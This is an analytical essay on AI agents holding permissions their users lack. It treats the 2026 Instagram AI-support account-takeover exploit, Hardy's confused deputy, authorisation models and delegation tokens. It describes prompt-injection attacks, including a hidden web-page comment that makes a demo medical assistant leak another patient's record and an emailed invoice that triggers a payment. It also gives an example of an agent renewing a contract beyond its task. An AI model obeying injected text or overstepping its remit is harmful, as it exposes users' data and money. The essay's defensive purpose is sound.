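# When an AI Agent Should Use Powers That the Person It Serves Does Not Have

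## How an AI agent comes to hold powers its users lack

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that answers questions and also takes actions, such as issuing a refund, correcting a record or resetting a password. The organisation that puts the agent to work, its deployer, decides what the agent can do inside the deployer's systems. The agent's user, meaning the person it is serving, can often do far less there. A bank customer cannot edit the bank's ledger, and somebody locked out of an online account cannot change anything in it. An agent serving these people has extra authority, meaning permissions that its user lacks. Human staff have held this kind of authority at banks for centuries and at help desks for decades. AI agents have only recently begun to take over some of this work. In the spring of 2026, one of them gave thousands of Instagram accounts to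 strangers.

### The Instagram account-recovery failure

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had a fair reason to hand account support to software. It reported in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that AI had made recovering a hacked account faster and simpler, and that the success rate of such recoveries had risen by more than 30%, in relative terms, in the US and Canada that year. In March 2026, Meta rolled out an AI support assistant on both apps (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords and change profile and privacy settings for users on Facebook, with Instagram to follow, and it typically responded in under five seconds. Meta had also begun to offer it to people who could not log in, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. The company promised that people would keep a key role in the "highest risk" decisions, but its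 examples were appeals against the disabling of an account and reports to law enforcement, not account recovery.

At the end of May, instructions for abusing the assistant spread on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) described the method from a video that pro-Iranian hackers had posted. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the victim's home town. He asked for a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker set a new password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reproduced a plainly worded message in which the attacker gives a username and an email address, promises to send the code, and ends with a thank-you. The hijacked accounts included those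 of the Obama White House, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force and the cosmetics chain Sephora. People who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to take the problem to a human being.

Meta gave its own explanation on 5 June in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the recovery tool, High Touch Support, "worked properly and functioned as intended", and the bug was in a separate code path. That code did not properly check that the email address the requester gave matched the one on the account, so the system sent reset links to unconnected addresses instead of rejecting the requests.

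Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the start of the breach at 17 April and its discovery at 31 May, just over six weeks later. Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool on the day it found the exploitation. However, The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* carried reports of attacks after Meta had announced a fix, and Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reported that the hijackings continued into the first week of June. Whittaker also reported that Meta had notified at least 20,225 people, while the Maine entry gives exactly 20,225. Meta described its count for Nebraska, 37 users, as an upper bound, because some of those logins may have come from the real owners. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, the number of hijacked accounts is probably somewhat below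 the number of people it warned.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, such as a code sent to a phone, did stop the attack. Meta told Nebraska that the intruder could log in after the reset only if the owner had not switched it on, and Krebs on Security reported that the hackers admitted their method failed on accounts with a second factor. Meta's automated identity check seems to have been less effective. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, which drew on the security blog The CyberSec Guru, the check was triggered on some accounts, but the attackers got past it with realistic selfie clips they had made by running the victim's public photos through AI video generators. Meta does not mention this check in its letter.

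Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, blamed the design. He argued that Meta had connected a support chatbot to something that could quickly complete the entire recovery process, and that nobody should build a support bot that permits a takeover in one step. Meta blamed a missing comparison between two email addresses. Both explanations can be right, because the missing comparison let strangers in and the tool's permissions determined how much they obtained. But it is unclear from Meta's letter how much the language model decided. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security, compared the assistant to human support staff deceived by a caller. If ordinary code was supposed to check the address, the attackers had nobody to deceive, and the case is weak evidence that language models are gullible. It is much better evidence that somebody has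 to establish what the person asking has a right to, which neither the model nor the code did at Meta for six weeks.

### Entitlement and permission

A depositor asks her bank for £200 from her account. The bank owes her the money, but she may not open the vault, take £200 and write the new balance in the ledger herself. If she did, a court would care little that she had calculated the balance correctly. The teller may do some or all of these things, despite owning none of the money.

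A permission is what a person or program is technically able and allowed to do in a system. An entitlement is what a person is due, whether or not that person has the permission to bring it about. Banking law has long treated a depositor's claim as an entitlement. In *Carman v. President of the Franklin Bank*, an 1884 Maryland case, the court took it as beyond doubt that someone who deposits money in his own name and his own right becomes the bank's creditor, and that the bank has contracted to pay his cheques as long as it holds enough of his funds. That contract entitles him to payment but does not give him permission to take the money from the bank himself.

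*Carman* also shows that entitlement to money can depend on facts that the name on an account does not reveal, such as who now holds an office. The people suing were former public examiners who had deposited money in their names as "Examiners of Edmondson avenue". A new statute ended their office and replaced them with a new board, and the bank paid the board the balance of $8,710.67. The court distinguished the case from that of an ordinary depositor.

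Distinguishing entitlement from permission makes the Instagram case easier to describe. The owner of a hijacked or locked account is entitled to it but temporarily has no permissions in it. The attacker had neither. The recovery tool had no entitlement to anything, but it had permission to give either of them access. Its purpose was to use that permission, which only it held, to restore the access that only the owner was entitled to. The system was supposed to tell owners from thieves by comparing email addresses. This check is imperfect because it rejects an owner who has lost her old email address along with her password and accepts a thief who has broken into her email.

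Account recovery also shows why an agent sometimes needs authority its users lack. A tool that could do only what locked-out people can do couldn't help them get back in. In other jobs the deployer has more choice, and may give an agent wide permissions simply because one powerful credential (a password or digital key that proves what a program is allowed to do) is easier to set up than many narrow ones.

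### Least privilege, and what it leaves open

Under the computer security principle of least privilege, a person or program should hold only the permissions its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles for protecting stored information. The reasoning is that mistakes and break-ins will happen anyway, and limiting permissions limits the damage they can do. For example, a program without access to payroll records can't corrupt them.

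Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline. A reservation agent, who in their day was a person at a terminal, can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. This example is more interesting than the usual explanation of least privilege because the airline doesn't suspect the reservation agent of anything. It withholds the permission so that it can choose who decides whether to release the list.

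They also described the protected subsystem, a collection of programs and data in which only those programs can touch the data directly. Everyone else must call the programs at specified entry points, much as a bank customer can change the ledger only through a teller, who follows the bank's procedure. Such a subsystem can enforce rules that a simple list of permitted users cannot express, such as requiring two users to agree before a file changes.

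The principle of least privilege guards against carelessly giving an agent more authority than its task needs. An agent that answers questions about store opening hours, for example, should not have a credential that can issue refunds. But some tasks need broad authority. An agent that resets lost passwords needs permission over every account, so it can comply fully with least privilege and still send a reset link to a thief. Least privilege limits how much authority an agent has beyond what its users have, but another standard has to govern which requests justify using that authority.

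### Hardy's compiler

The standard account of how a program misuses such authority is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which concerns a much simpler program than an AI agent. It tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file, and the compiler would write optional debugging output there.

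Tymshare's engineers then changed the compiler to record statistics on which language features people used, in a file that was also in SYSX. To let the compiler write that file, they gave it what Hardy calls a home files licence, which let a program write files in its own home directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file, which it did because the compiler held the licence. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

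Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler for each new one. The operating system's own rules for opening a file also kept growing. Each new clause that let programs open files in some situation made a secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a program that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

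Hardy's most striking observation is that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone else gave the compiler a licence for an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Meta has not explained how its own gap arose, so the comparison can only go so far. Still, a tool that works as intended, combined with other code that fails to check the conditions the tool relies on, is the sort of trouble Hardy was describing.

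He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer who ran the compiler lent it the customer's own authority over files. The licence gave it Tymshare's authority over SYSX. The statistics called for Tymshare's authority and the debugging output for the customer's, but the compiler had no means of indicating which one it was drawing on, so the operating system accepted whichever would open the file. Hardy wrote that it served "two masters", and he named the result a confused deputy: a program led to use its own authority for someone who had no right to that use. (His remedy was to fuse the name of a file with the authority to write it, so that whoever supplied the one had to supply the other.)

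An AI agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, with several complications. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how agents become deputies: they hold the deployer's credentials, act as their users and read material from strangers, all within a single context, the text on which the model bases its next step. Hardy's compiler followed fixed instructions, whereas a language model's choices are probabilistic and vary with the wording of its input. Authority may also pass through a chain of people, agents and services, while the Tymshare case involved one program and one customer. Finally, the harmful request may arrive in a document or email written by someone who never deals with the agent.

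In the paper's example of such a case, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes that request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the restriction that the job was only to read. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. The service can verify that the caller is genuine, but it cannot detect that a sentence in a stranger's email caused the call or that the user had authorised only a summary.

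### A definition that also fits honest service

It would be convenient if the definition of a confused deputy told us which uses of extra authority are wrong. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives the cleanest formal version, and it does not. Gallo defines a privilege as a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r, such as writing to a particular file. Each person or program p has a set of privileges, Priv(p). A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

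1. U lacks the privilege: (o, r) ∉ Priv(U).
2. D has it: (o, r) ∈ Priv(D).
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D executes (o, r).

The Tymshare case meets all four conditions: the customer could not write to the billing file, the compiler could, the customer gave the compiler the file's name, and the compiler wrote to it.

Suppose the depositor asks the teller for her £200. Let (o, r) be the operation of debiting her entry in the ledger, which the teller has permission to do and she does not. Because she asks, the teller debits the entry and hands over the notes. All four conditions hold again, although nobody was confused or did anything wrong. The Instagram tool allows a closer comparison because the operation is the same in the legitimate case and the attack. Neither a locked-out owner nor an attacker can reset the account's password, but the tool can, and it sends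 a link to whichever of them asks. The definition so far does not distinguish these two cases, because none of the four conditions covers what each person was due.

One response is to accept this result and count every such case as a failure. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) comes close to doing so. It defines the failure by the same gap in permissions and adds that the agent should have recognised that it must act with the user's permissions, not its own. In the paper's example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent to show every salary in the company, and the agent does so using the access it has for administrative work. Most people would agree that the agent went wrong, but the example is persuasive because the employee had no claim to see the salaries. If she had asked only for her own salary from the same database, the paper's rule would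 still count the agent's answer as an equal failure. The rule would also fault a bank teller who pays out a withdrawal, because the customer isn't allowed to open the till herself.

Other definitions locate the fault in how the request influences the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent with legitimate authority that an attacker manipulates, through injected content, into serving the attacker's goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission sending a request to another that has it, and the second agent accepting the request as a legitimate, sanctioned instruction. These definitions are an improvement because they do not fault the honest teller, but they presuppose an answer to the question at issue, since one must already know which instructions were legitimate. The definition in *Delegation Without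 Trust* also fits the Instagram attackers badly, since they opened a chat and asked, without injecting anything into a document.

Gallo saw the difficulty and refined the definition to start from what the requester is entitled to *cause*, which can include more than the requester can do directly. Someone who buys a book online cannot move money between banks, but she is entitled to cause the payment, so the payment gateway that moves the money is delegating properly. The compiler acts on its own behalf when it writes its statistics, and the customer's authority is irrelevant. The remaining case is the confused deputy, which applies its authority to a target the request picked out, for an action the requester was not entitled to cause.

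Including entitlement in the definition is a real advance, but a deployer can use the definition only after someone has worked out what each requester is entitled to cause and written it down in terms a machine can check. This is easy for a purchase, but it is most of the problem when a person who has lost her phone, her email and her password swears that an account is hers. Gallo acknowledges that the model restricts what a deputy may do in response to a request but doesn't settle when a deputy may begin an action of its own, under its own privileges. An agent that someone has manipulated might therefore treat a stranger's request as its own initiative.

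### Three uses of extra authority

That gap matters because agents, like tellers, use their extra authority for more than giving people what they are due. It helps to separate three uses of that authority, because a safeguard that works for one can ruin another.

An agent may deliver what the user is owed, such as the withdrawal or a reset link sent to the address on the account. To do this correctly, the agent mostly has to establish facts, including who the person is, what the deployer owes her, and whether she has already received it. It can err by giving the thing to the wrong person or by failing to give it to the right one. The Instagram failure was an error of the first kind, in a tool that Meta had introduced to reduce the second. The people who told 404 Media that they could not reach a human had experienced both.

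The agent may also grant an exception, giving the user something she has no claim to. For example, a bank waives a late fee for a customer of twenty years, or a shop accepts a return a week after the deadline. Such favours are the deployer's to give, so the agent needs some reason to think the deployer has authorised it to grant them, and it should treat the next customer in the same position the same way. Exceptions are hard to fit into the formal definitions. Even under Gallo's refined version, a fee waiver looks like a confused deputy problem, because the customer picked out the fee, she was not entitled to cause its removal, and the agent removed it because she asked. One can defend the waiver as the agent's own act on the deployer's behalf, but Gallo's model has no rule for classifying it that way. Since no well-run bank treats every exception as misuse, something outside the definition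 has to distinguish exceptions the agent grants legitimately from those it is tricked into granting.

An agent may also refuse or delay. It can hold a transfer that looks like fraud, demand further proof, or lock an account until someone has looked at it. Even declining to act is a use of extra authority here, because the user cannot override the refusal. Meta did this on a large scale after the breach, when it put every potentially affected account behind a mandatory checkpoint, so that even rightful owners had to authenticate before they could get in. The definition of a confused deputy does not cover an agent that only refuses, even if it wrongly turns away every locked-out owner, because the fourth condition requires the deputy to execute something.

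A single request can call for any of these, depending on what the agent learns. For example, the owner who has lost access to her old email address wants the link sent to a new one. If she can prove in some other way that the account is hers, sending the link gives her what she is due. If she can't quite meet the required standard of proof, and the agent sends the link because her story is convincing, it has made an exception, and if the real owner is someone else, that person will be harmed. If the agent tells her to wait two days while it writes to the old address, it has used the deployer's power to make her wait. The delay may save her account or lose her a week's trade. Her words could be the same in each case, and they could also be the words of the attacker in the Telegram video. When the agent's permissions allow several actions and no rule settles which to take, whoever chooses is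 exercising discretion.

There are four views about who or what should determine whether an agent uses authority its user lacks. The strictest is that an agent should never do what its user lacks permission to do, so that it has no extra authority to misuse. The second is that agents will hold extra authority, and that fixed rules, running in ordinary code outside the language model, should determine every use of it. The third, which is more permissive, is that the agent itself should exercise discretion within set bounds, as trained staff do at banks and help desks. The fourth is that a named person should hold the extra authority, decide whether to use it and answer for the result, while the agent only prepares the case.

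## The view that an agent should never exceed its user's permissions

The strictest view appeals to developers who do not trust language models. Ayende (2025), in *AI Agents Security*, argues that anyone can get round an agent's instructions with a forcefully worded message. He would rather make the forbidden action impossible than pay for a smarter model or for a second model to check the first. He wants the deployer to treat the agent as an outsider, even if the deployer built it, and to give it exactly the access its user has. He compares the agent to a defence lawyer visiting a client in prison. The prison lets the lawyer in but does not assume that the lawyer is on its side.

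In Ayende's example of an online shop, the agent can read the current customer's invoices, search the catalogue and add items to her basket, all of which she could do herself on the website, though more slowly. To change anything, the agent must use the same programming interface as everyone else, which applies the shop's usual rules and keeps a record. If the customer talks the agent into looking up her neighbour's orders, the attempt fails even if the agent doesn't notice the trick, just as it would if she edited the customer number in the web address. Ayende concludes that the agent can do no damage that the user couldn't do alone.

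Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that when someone exercises an entitlement through an authorised delegate, the delegate needs no entitlement of its own, because it is only that person's means of exercising theirs. They conclude that websites should not block users' agents without good reason. This makes the user's access the minimum an agent should have, whereas Ayende makes it the maximum. Their argument does give Ayende's limit some support, since an agent that gets all its authority from its user cannot have more than the user does. But that support does not extend to an agent that a bank puts in a teller's place, because its authority, like the teller's, comes from the bank.

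### The overlap of two sets of permissions

Deployers rarely want an agent to have everything its user has. A customer can close her account, and a shopping assistant has no need to. The usual rule is therefore that an agent D, working for a user U, can do only what both of them have permission to do. In Gallo's notation, where Priv(p) is the set of privileges that p holds:

Effective permissions = Priv(D) ∩ Priv(U)

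In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) build an authorisation system along these lines. Their agents can act only under a user's delegation, and the system checks each action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited at that moment.

This rule makes a confused deputy impossible under Gallo's basic definition, which requires the user to lack the privilege that the agent exercises. Under the rule, the agent can execute only what both it and the user are permitted to do. This holds however easily the model is fooled and whatever it has read. But the system must know who the user is, and the rule can't correct a mistake in the user's own permissions. If a company mistakenly lets every employee open the salary file, the rule won't stop their agents from opening it.

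The same argument rules out the honest teller, but defenders of the view have a good answer. The bank can give the depositor a narrower permission to submit withdrawals, and its software can check each one against her balance before changing the ledger. Her agent can then submit a withdrawal for her. Much of what a user is owed can be turned into a permission this way, and Ayende's shop does the same by making the agent order through the ordinary interface.

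### Tokens that name two parties

To apply the overlap rule, a service has to identify both the agent making a request and the person the agent is acting for. It usually gets this information from a token, a piece of data that a program sends with its request. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) specifies how a program can exchange one token for another. The standard extends OAuth, a widely used framework for letting one program access another on someone's behalf.

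When the user logs in, the system produces a "subject token" that identifies her. The agent sends this to an authorisation server, together with an "actor token" that identifies the agent. The server checks both and, if its policy allows, issues a new token for a particular service. The new token's "sub" field identifies the user, and its "act" field identifies the agent. The token can also list the operations it covers, and it may expire quickly (after a minute, in one of the standard's examples). The service that receives it can check what each party may do and log both names. In this arrangement, called on-behalf-of access, the agent acts under its own name but within the user's permissions.

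If the agent sends only the subject token, the new token identifies only the user, and the service cannot distinguish the agent from her. This is called impersonation. It still satisfies Ayende's rule, because the agent gets no more permissions than the user has. But the service can't apply tighter limits to the agent or record which of them acted. Services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it, South (2025) warns in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity.

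Many users give the agent their password instead of a token. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as common and says it destroys accountability. An agent with the password can typically do whatever the user can, for as long as the password works.

### A patient asks for somebody else's record

The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately flawed medical assistant, FailMed AI, to show what happens without such a limit. A patient, John Doe, patient number 1, logs in and chats with the assistant. The assistant runs on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and can call a function that returns the medical history for any patient number.

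Doe asked for the history of patient 2 and got it. Quarkslab then instructed the assistant to access only the records of the patient who was logged in, and the same request failed. But Quarkslab got around this instruction with a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Quarkslab gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment saying that accurate analysis required the full history of patient 2. The assistant fetched the history and printed it.

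The repair that worked was a check in the function. Before fetching anything, the function compared the requested number with the logged-in patient's number, which it took from the login session and not from the model. When Quarkslab repeated the injection with the original, weaker instructions, the function refused. Quarkslab also gave a shorter version in which the model doesn't supply a number and the function returns the record of whoever is logged in.

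In a hospital where the assistant and the records service are separate systems, a token could replace the session. The token sent with the assistant's request would list patient 1 in the "sub" field and the assistant in the "act" field. Because patient 1 has no permission to read record 2, the service would refuse the request and log both names.

FailMed is a toy system that uses a model far behind current ones, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a modern assistant would obey the hidden comment. It is better evidence for the fix, which would work equally well with a worse model.

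### Narrowing at each hand-off

Agents increasingly pass parts of a job to other agents. Suppose a manager who can read and edit a budget asks an agent to summarise it, and that agent has a second agent read it. The second agent needs permission to read the budget but not to edit it. If Kᵢ is the set of permissions that the i-th agent receives, the rule is that Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ, meaning that each agent can pass on only permissions it has received.

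*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that if each hand-off can only remove permissions or add conditions, no agent in the chain, however long, can hold more than the original grant. The proof is by induction, since a subset of a subset is still a subset. It assumes that an enforcement point verifies the credential at every step. These checks seem fast enough to be practical, since the paper cites one system that checked 5,400 generated chains at about 0.22 milliseconds per hand-off.

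Ordinary token exchange does not guarantee this narrowing. A token can list earlier agents by nesting one "act" field inside another, but Jones and colleagues specify that services must ignore those earlier agents when deciding on access. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation does not reduce the authority passed along it. An agent can request a smaller scope, but the standard doesn't require the server to grant one. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent can even receive a token with a wider scope than an intermediary earlier in the chain had.

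Narrowing would have stopped the payment in the case of the emailed invoices. If the first agent had been able to pass on only read permission, the payment service would have rejected the finance agent's call, no matter what the message to the finance agent left out.

Some newer kinds of token, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let their holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. But South notes that if the user later withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear way to immediately cancel the copies that agents further down the chain already hold.

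Narrowing also can't repair a first grant that was too wide. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the choice of scope may depend on a model, and if that choice is bad, the cryptography preserves the bad limits. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email. Nothing in the token prevents the agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

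### Agent identity standards in late 2026

A company can largely build on-behalf-of access for its own staff today. South judged in October 2025 that existing OAuth frameworks work well when an agent uses several tools within one organisation while its user is present. They may fall short when the agent crosses between organisations, works long after the user has left, or serves several people at once. South found no popular protocol for an agent shared by a team whose members have different permissions. Extending the overlap rule to everybody in the conversation would limit the agent to what the least trusted participant can see.

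Standards bodies are working on the gaps but have not closed them. In March 2026, a community group of the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that users and agents expect finer-grained control than existing identity systems deliver. In April, McGuinness (2026) proposed a consistent way to represent a delegated agent across different kinds of token, which existing specifications lack. The proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, was an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind RFC 8693, with an expiry date of 1 November. NIST also points to Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification meant to carry authorisation details down a chain of people and agents and help ensure that authority shrinks along the way.

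NIST's work on agent identity and authorization is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, NIST asked basic questions, such as what information should identify an agent and whether its identity should be fixed or change with the task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, which apply well beyond agents. But on the agent project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), NIST still invites comments to inform a draft project description. NIST expects consumer services to be harder than workplaces, because a business has little control over the agent a customer brings and may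 not be able to tell it from the customer.

### Harm to the agent's own user

Even with perfect standards, an agent confined to its user's permissions can use them in ways that harm her. Henry, a reader of Ayende's post, imagined a stranger sharing a helpful-looking prompt with a hidden instruction to buy gift cards and send them to the stranger. The agent would be permitted to do this because the user is allowed to buy gift cards. Henry added that even without an attacker, a model might misunderstand and multiply her automatic monthly contribution by ten.

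Ayende replied that a risk to the user differs from a risk to the system. In Ayende's example, a caller who poses as a woman's grandson and asks her for gift cards to pay his bail is a problem for her but not for the bank. Ayende would consider it a very different problem if the same caller could fool the bank's teller.

I think this view is right that restricting permissions limits the damage an agent can do, which matters a lot. The Instagram tool could hand over anyone's account, which would have been impossible if it had only one customer's permissions.

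The argument is less convincing about responsibility. The caller fooled the grandmother herself, whereas a prompt injection manipulates software that the bank supplied, and she may never see the message that did it. The damage also isn't always small. Henry worried about users who work inside the system, such as bank representatives, HR staff and developers with temporary access to live systems. An HR officer's agent could leak every salary in the company without exceeding her permissions. And if thousands of customers' agents read the same poisoned web page, the combined loss could be large even though each agent can reach only one customer's account.

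Under the overlap rule, the deployer can still reduce this harm by setting the agent's own permissions well below the user's. A shop could let the agent fill a basket but not pay for it. The agent could instead ask the user to approve each payment through a prompt on their phone, using an existing protocol that *AI Identity* (2026) describes. However, NIST warns that people who get too many of these prompts start to approve them without thinking.

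### Customers with no permissions to borrow

When a customer is locked out of her account, Priv(U) is empty for that account, so its overlap with the agent's permissions is empty too, however much authority the agent holds. Token exchange also fails, because the request requires a subject token and she can't log in to get one. A support agent could create a token for her after hearing her story, but it would then be using its own authority to decide that she is the owner, which this view forbids.

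A defender of the view can reply that a conventional recovery page or a member of staff should handle account recovery instead of an agent. That is a reasonable position after the Instagram failure, but the page or the employee then holds the extra authority, and the view includes no guidance on how to use it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that delegation and impersonation don't cover every situation, since a party may also act directly on its own behalf. Account recovery is one such situation, because the company uses its own power over the account to keep its promise to the owner.

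Other users have fewer permissions than they should. Suppose a daughter has a signed document that lets her manage her father's medical care, but nobody at the hospital has entered it in the system. An agent limited to her permissions must refuse to show her his record until someone with more authority updates the system. The same limit prevents an agent from waiving fees or placing fraud holds. It can decline to submit a suspicious payment, but it can't stop the user, or a thief with the user's password, from submitting it directly.

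### Answers that depend on other people's data

Suppose a patient asks an agent for the next free appointment, which depends on everyone else's bookings. She isn't allowed to read the clinic's calendar, which shows who is coming and perhaps why, so an agent with only her permissions can't read it either.

The clinic can solve this with a narrow interface, a small program that accepts a doctor's name and a range of dates and returns only the free times. The patient gets permission to call the program, and her agent inherits that permission. Ayende's shop does something similar when it tells the agent whether a product is in stock but not how many are left. Even a narrow answer can reveal something, since someone who checks the free times just before and just after a neighbour phones the clinic may learn when the neighbour's appointment is. But the clinic can decide in advance how much to disclose,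 and a prompt injection cannot make the program return a name, because it has no code to do so.

To handle the patient's request, the program has to read the whole calendar, which she cannot do herself. It is therefore an intermediary with extra authority, and it meets all four conditions of Gallo's basic definition. Quarkslab's repaired function is another, since it can still access every patient's record, even though it fetches only the right one. In both cases, the deployer has moved the extra authority out of the language model and into a few lines of ordinary code. Such code is much easier to inspect than a model, but it can still misuse its authority, as Hardy's compiler did.

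The interface also handles only the requests its designers anticipated. Suppose a patient with a worrying new symptom asks for an appointment today, and the calendar is full. A receptionist might notice that the three o'clock booking is a routine check-up and ask that patient whether he could come tomorrow instead. An agent that can see only free times doesn't know what the booking is for, so it will tell her there are no appointments today.

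## The view that fixed rules outside the model should decide

The clinic's free-times program has more authority than the patients who use it, and few people would object, because it can do only what its code allows. On the second view, agents in general should be limited in the same way. The language model can propose uses of the agent's extra authority, but only ordinary code can approve them.

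### From Hardy's capabilities to certified transactions

Tymshare first repaired its confused compiler by adding a system call that Hardy describes as switching hats. Before opening a file, the compiler could specify whether it was using its own licence or the authority of the customer who ran it. If a customer named the billing file for debugging output, the compiler would try to open it on the customer's authority, and the operating system would refuse. But Hardy saw no obvious way to extend the call to some of Tymshare's other programs, which needed more than two sources of authority, or to authority over things other than files.

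Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a thing and lets its holder use it, like a locker key. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for wherever the debugging output should go. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability to give for that file, and knowing its name wouldn't help because the compiler would no longer accept names, so nobody would have to remember to add a check. Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage, but systems built on them were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists.

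A shop could use the same idea by giving its support agent, at the start of each chat, a capability for only the signed-in customer's orders. The protection depends on how narrow the capability is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a capability for an entire email service still lets the agent write to anyone. The review found no agent framework that applies this approach all the way from the user to the final tool.

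Even a narrow capability for one order doesn't determine how much of its price the shop should refund. Businesses had long faced this kind of problem, and in April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned business practice into a security model. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier research had favoured secrecy, which defence agencies wanted, over data integrity, which businesses needed. Their policy combined an audit trail, separation of duties (dividing work so that nobody can both carry out and conceal a wrongful transaction) and what they called well-formed transactions.

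A well-formed transaction changes data only in ways that keep it consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does by matching every debit with a credit. In Clark and Wilson's model, a clerk can't edit the ledger directly. She runs a certified program, and the system lists who may run which programs on which data. Whoever certifies a program may not run it. Outside input, such as typed text, is untrusted, and a certified program must either turn it into a valid entry or reject it. This requirement suits language models well, since a shop can treat its model's output as if a stranger had typed it.

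### Writing down what the clerk used to check

*AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, a June 2026 essay on the programming site Stack Overflow, applied this reasoning to the Instagram failure. It argues that companies never wrote much of their authorisation into software because they relied on the discretion of the person handling each request. A support worker who saw a stranger trying to change a celebrity's recovery email would have sensed something wrong and refused. When an agent replaces that worker, the systems behind it still depend on somebody exercising judgment. The essay therefore advises developers to identify what the person used to check and write those checks in code.

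In the first version of its sample code, a function receives an account and a new email address, saves the address and sends a reset link to it. In the second version, the function also receives a "principal", the identity of whoever is behind the request, and stops unless that principal owns the account. As in Quarkslab's repaired function, the identity comes from the authenticated session and never from the chat.

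This is a good fix for a customer who has signed in. But it would block a locked-out owner as well as a thief, so the deployer would need another rule for the owner, based on something like the address on file. Meta had such a rule and says a bug in ordinary code made it fail, so rules outside the model can fail too. They are still easier to repair than the model, since a programmer can find the faulty line and test the correction.

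OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, describes a subtler failure. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing would stop without the service, so the agent tries to renew the subscription. The vendor is approved and the price is within the agent's payment limit, but renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI contrasts the agent with an employee, who would recognise a new commitment and refer it upwards, and with conventional software, which would stop because renewal was outside its rules. The agent might pay for the renewal because it reasons that this helps with its task.

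OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to the task it was given and requiring approval, through a boundary the agent doesn't control, before it makes any new commitment. To place these boundaries, OpenAI asks companies to work out an agent's "maximum completed effect", meaning the most consequential outcome it can produce before somebody or something else must make an independent decision. For an agent that can draft a payment but not send it, that effect is a draft. The measure is useful because it doesn't depend on how well the agent usually behaves. Companies need to apply it carefully when information is involved, though. In OpenAI's example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, requiring approval before it sends anything doesn't undo its reading of sensitive records or stop them leaking by another permitted route.

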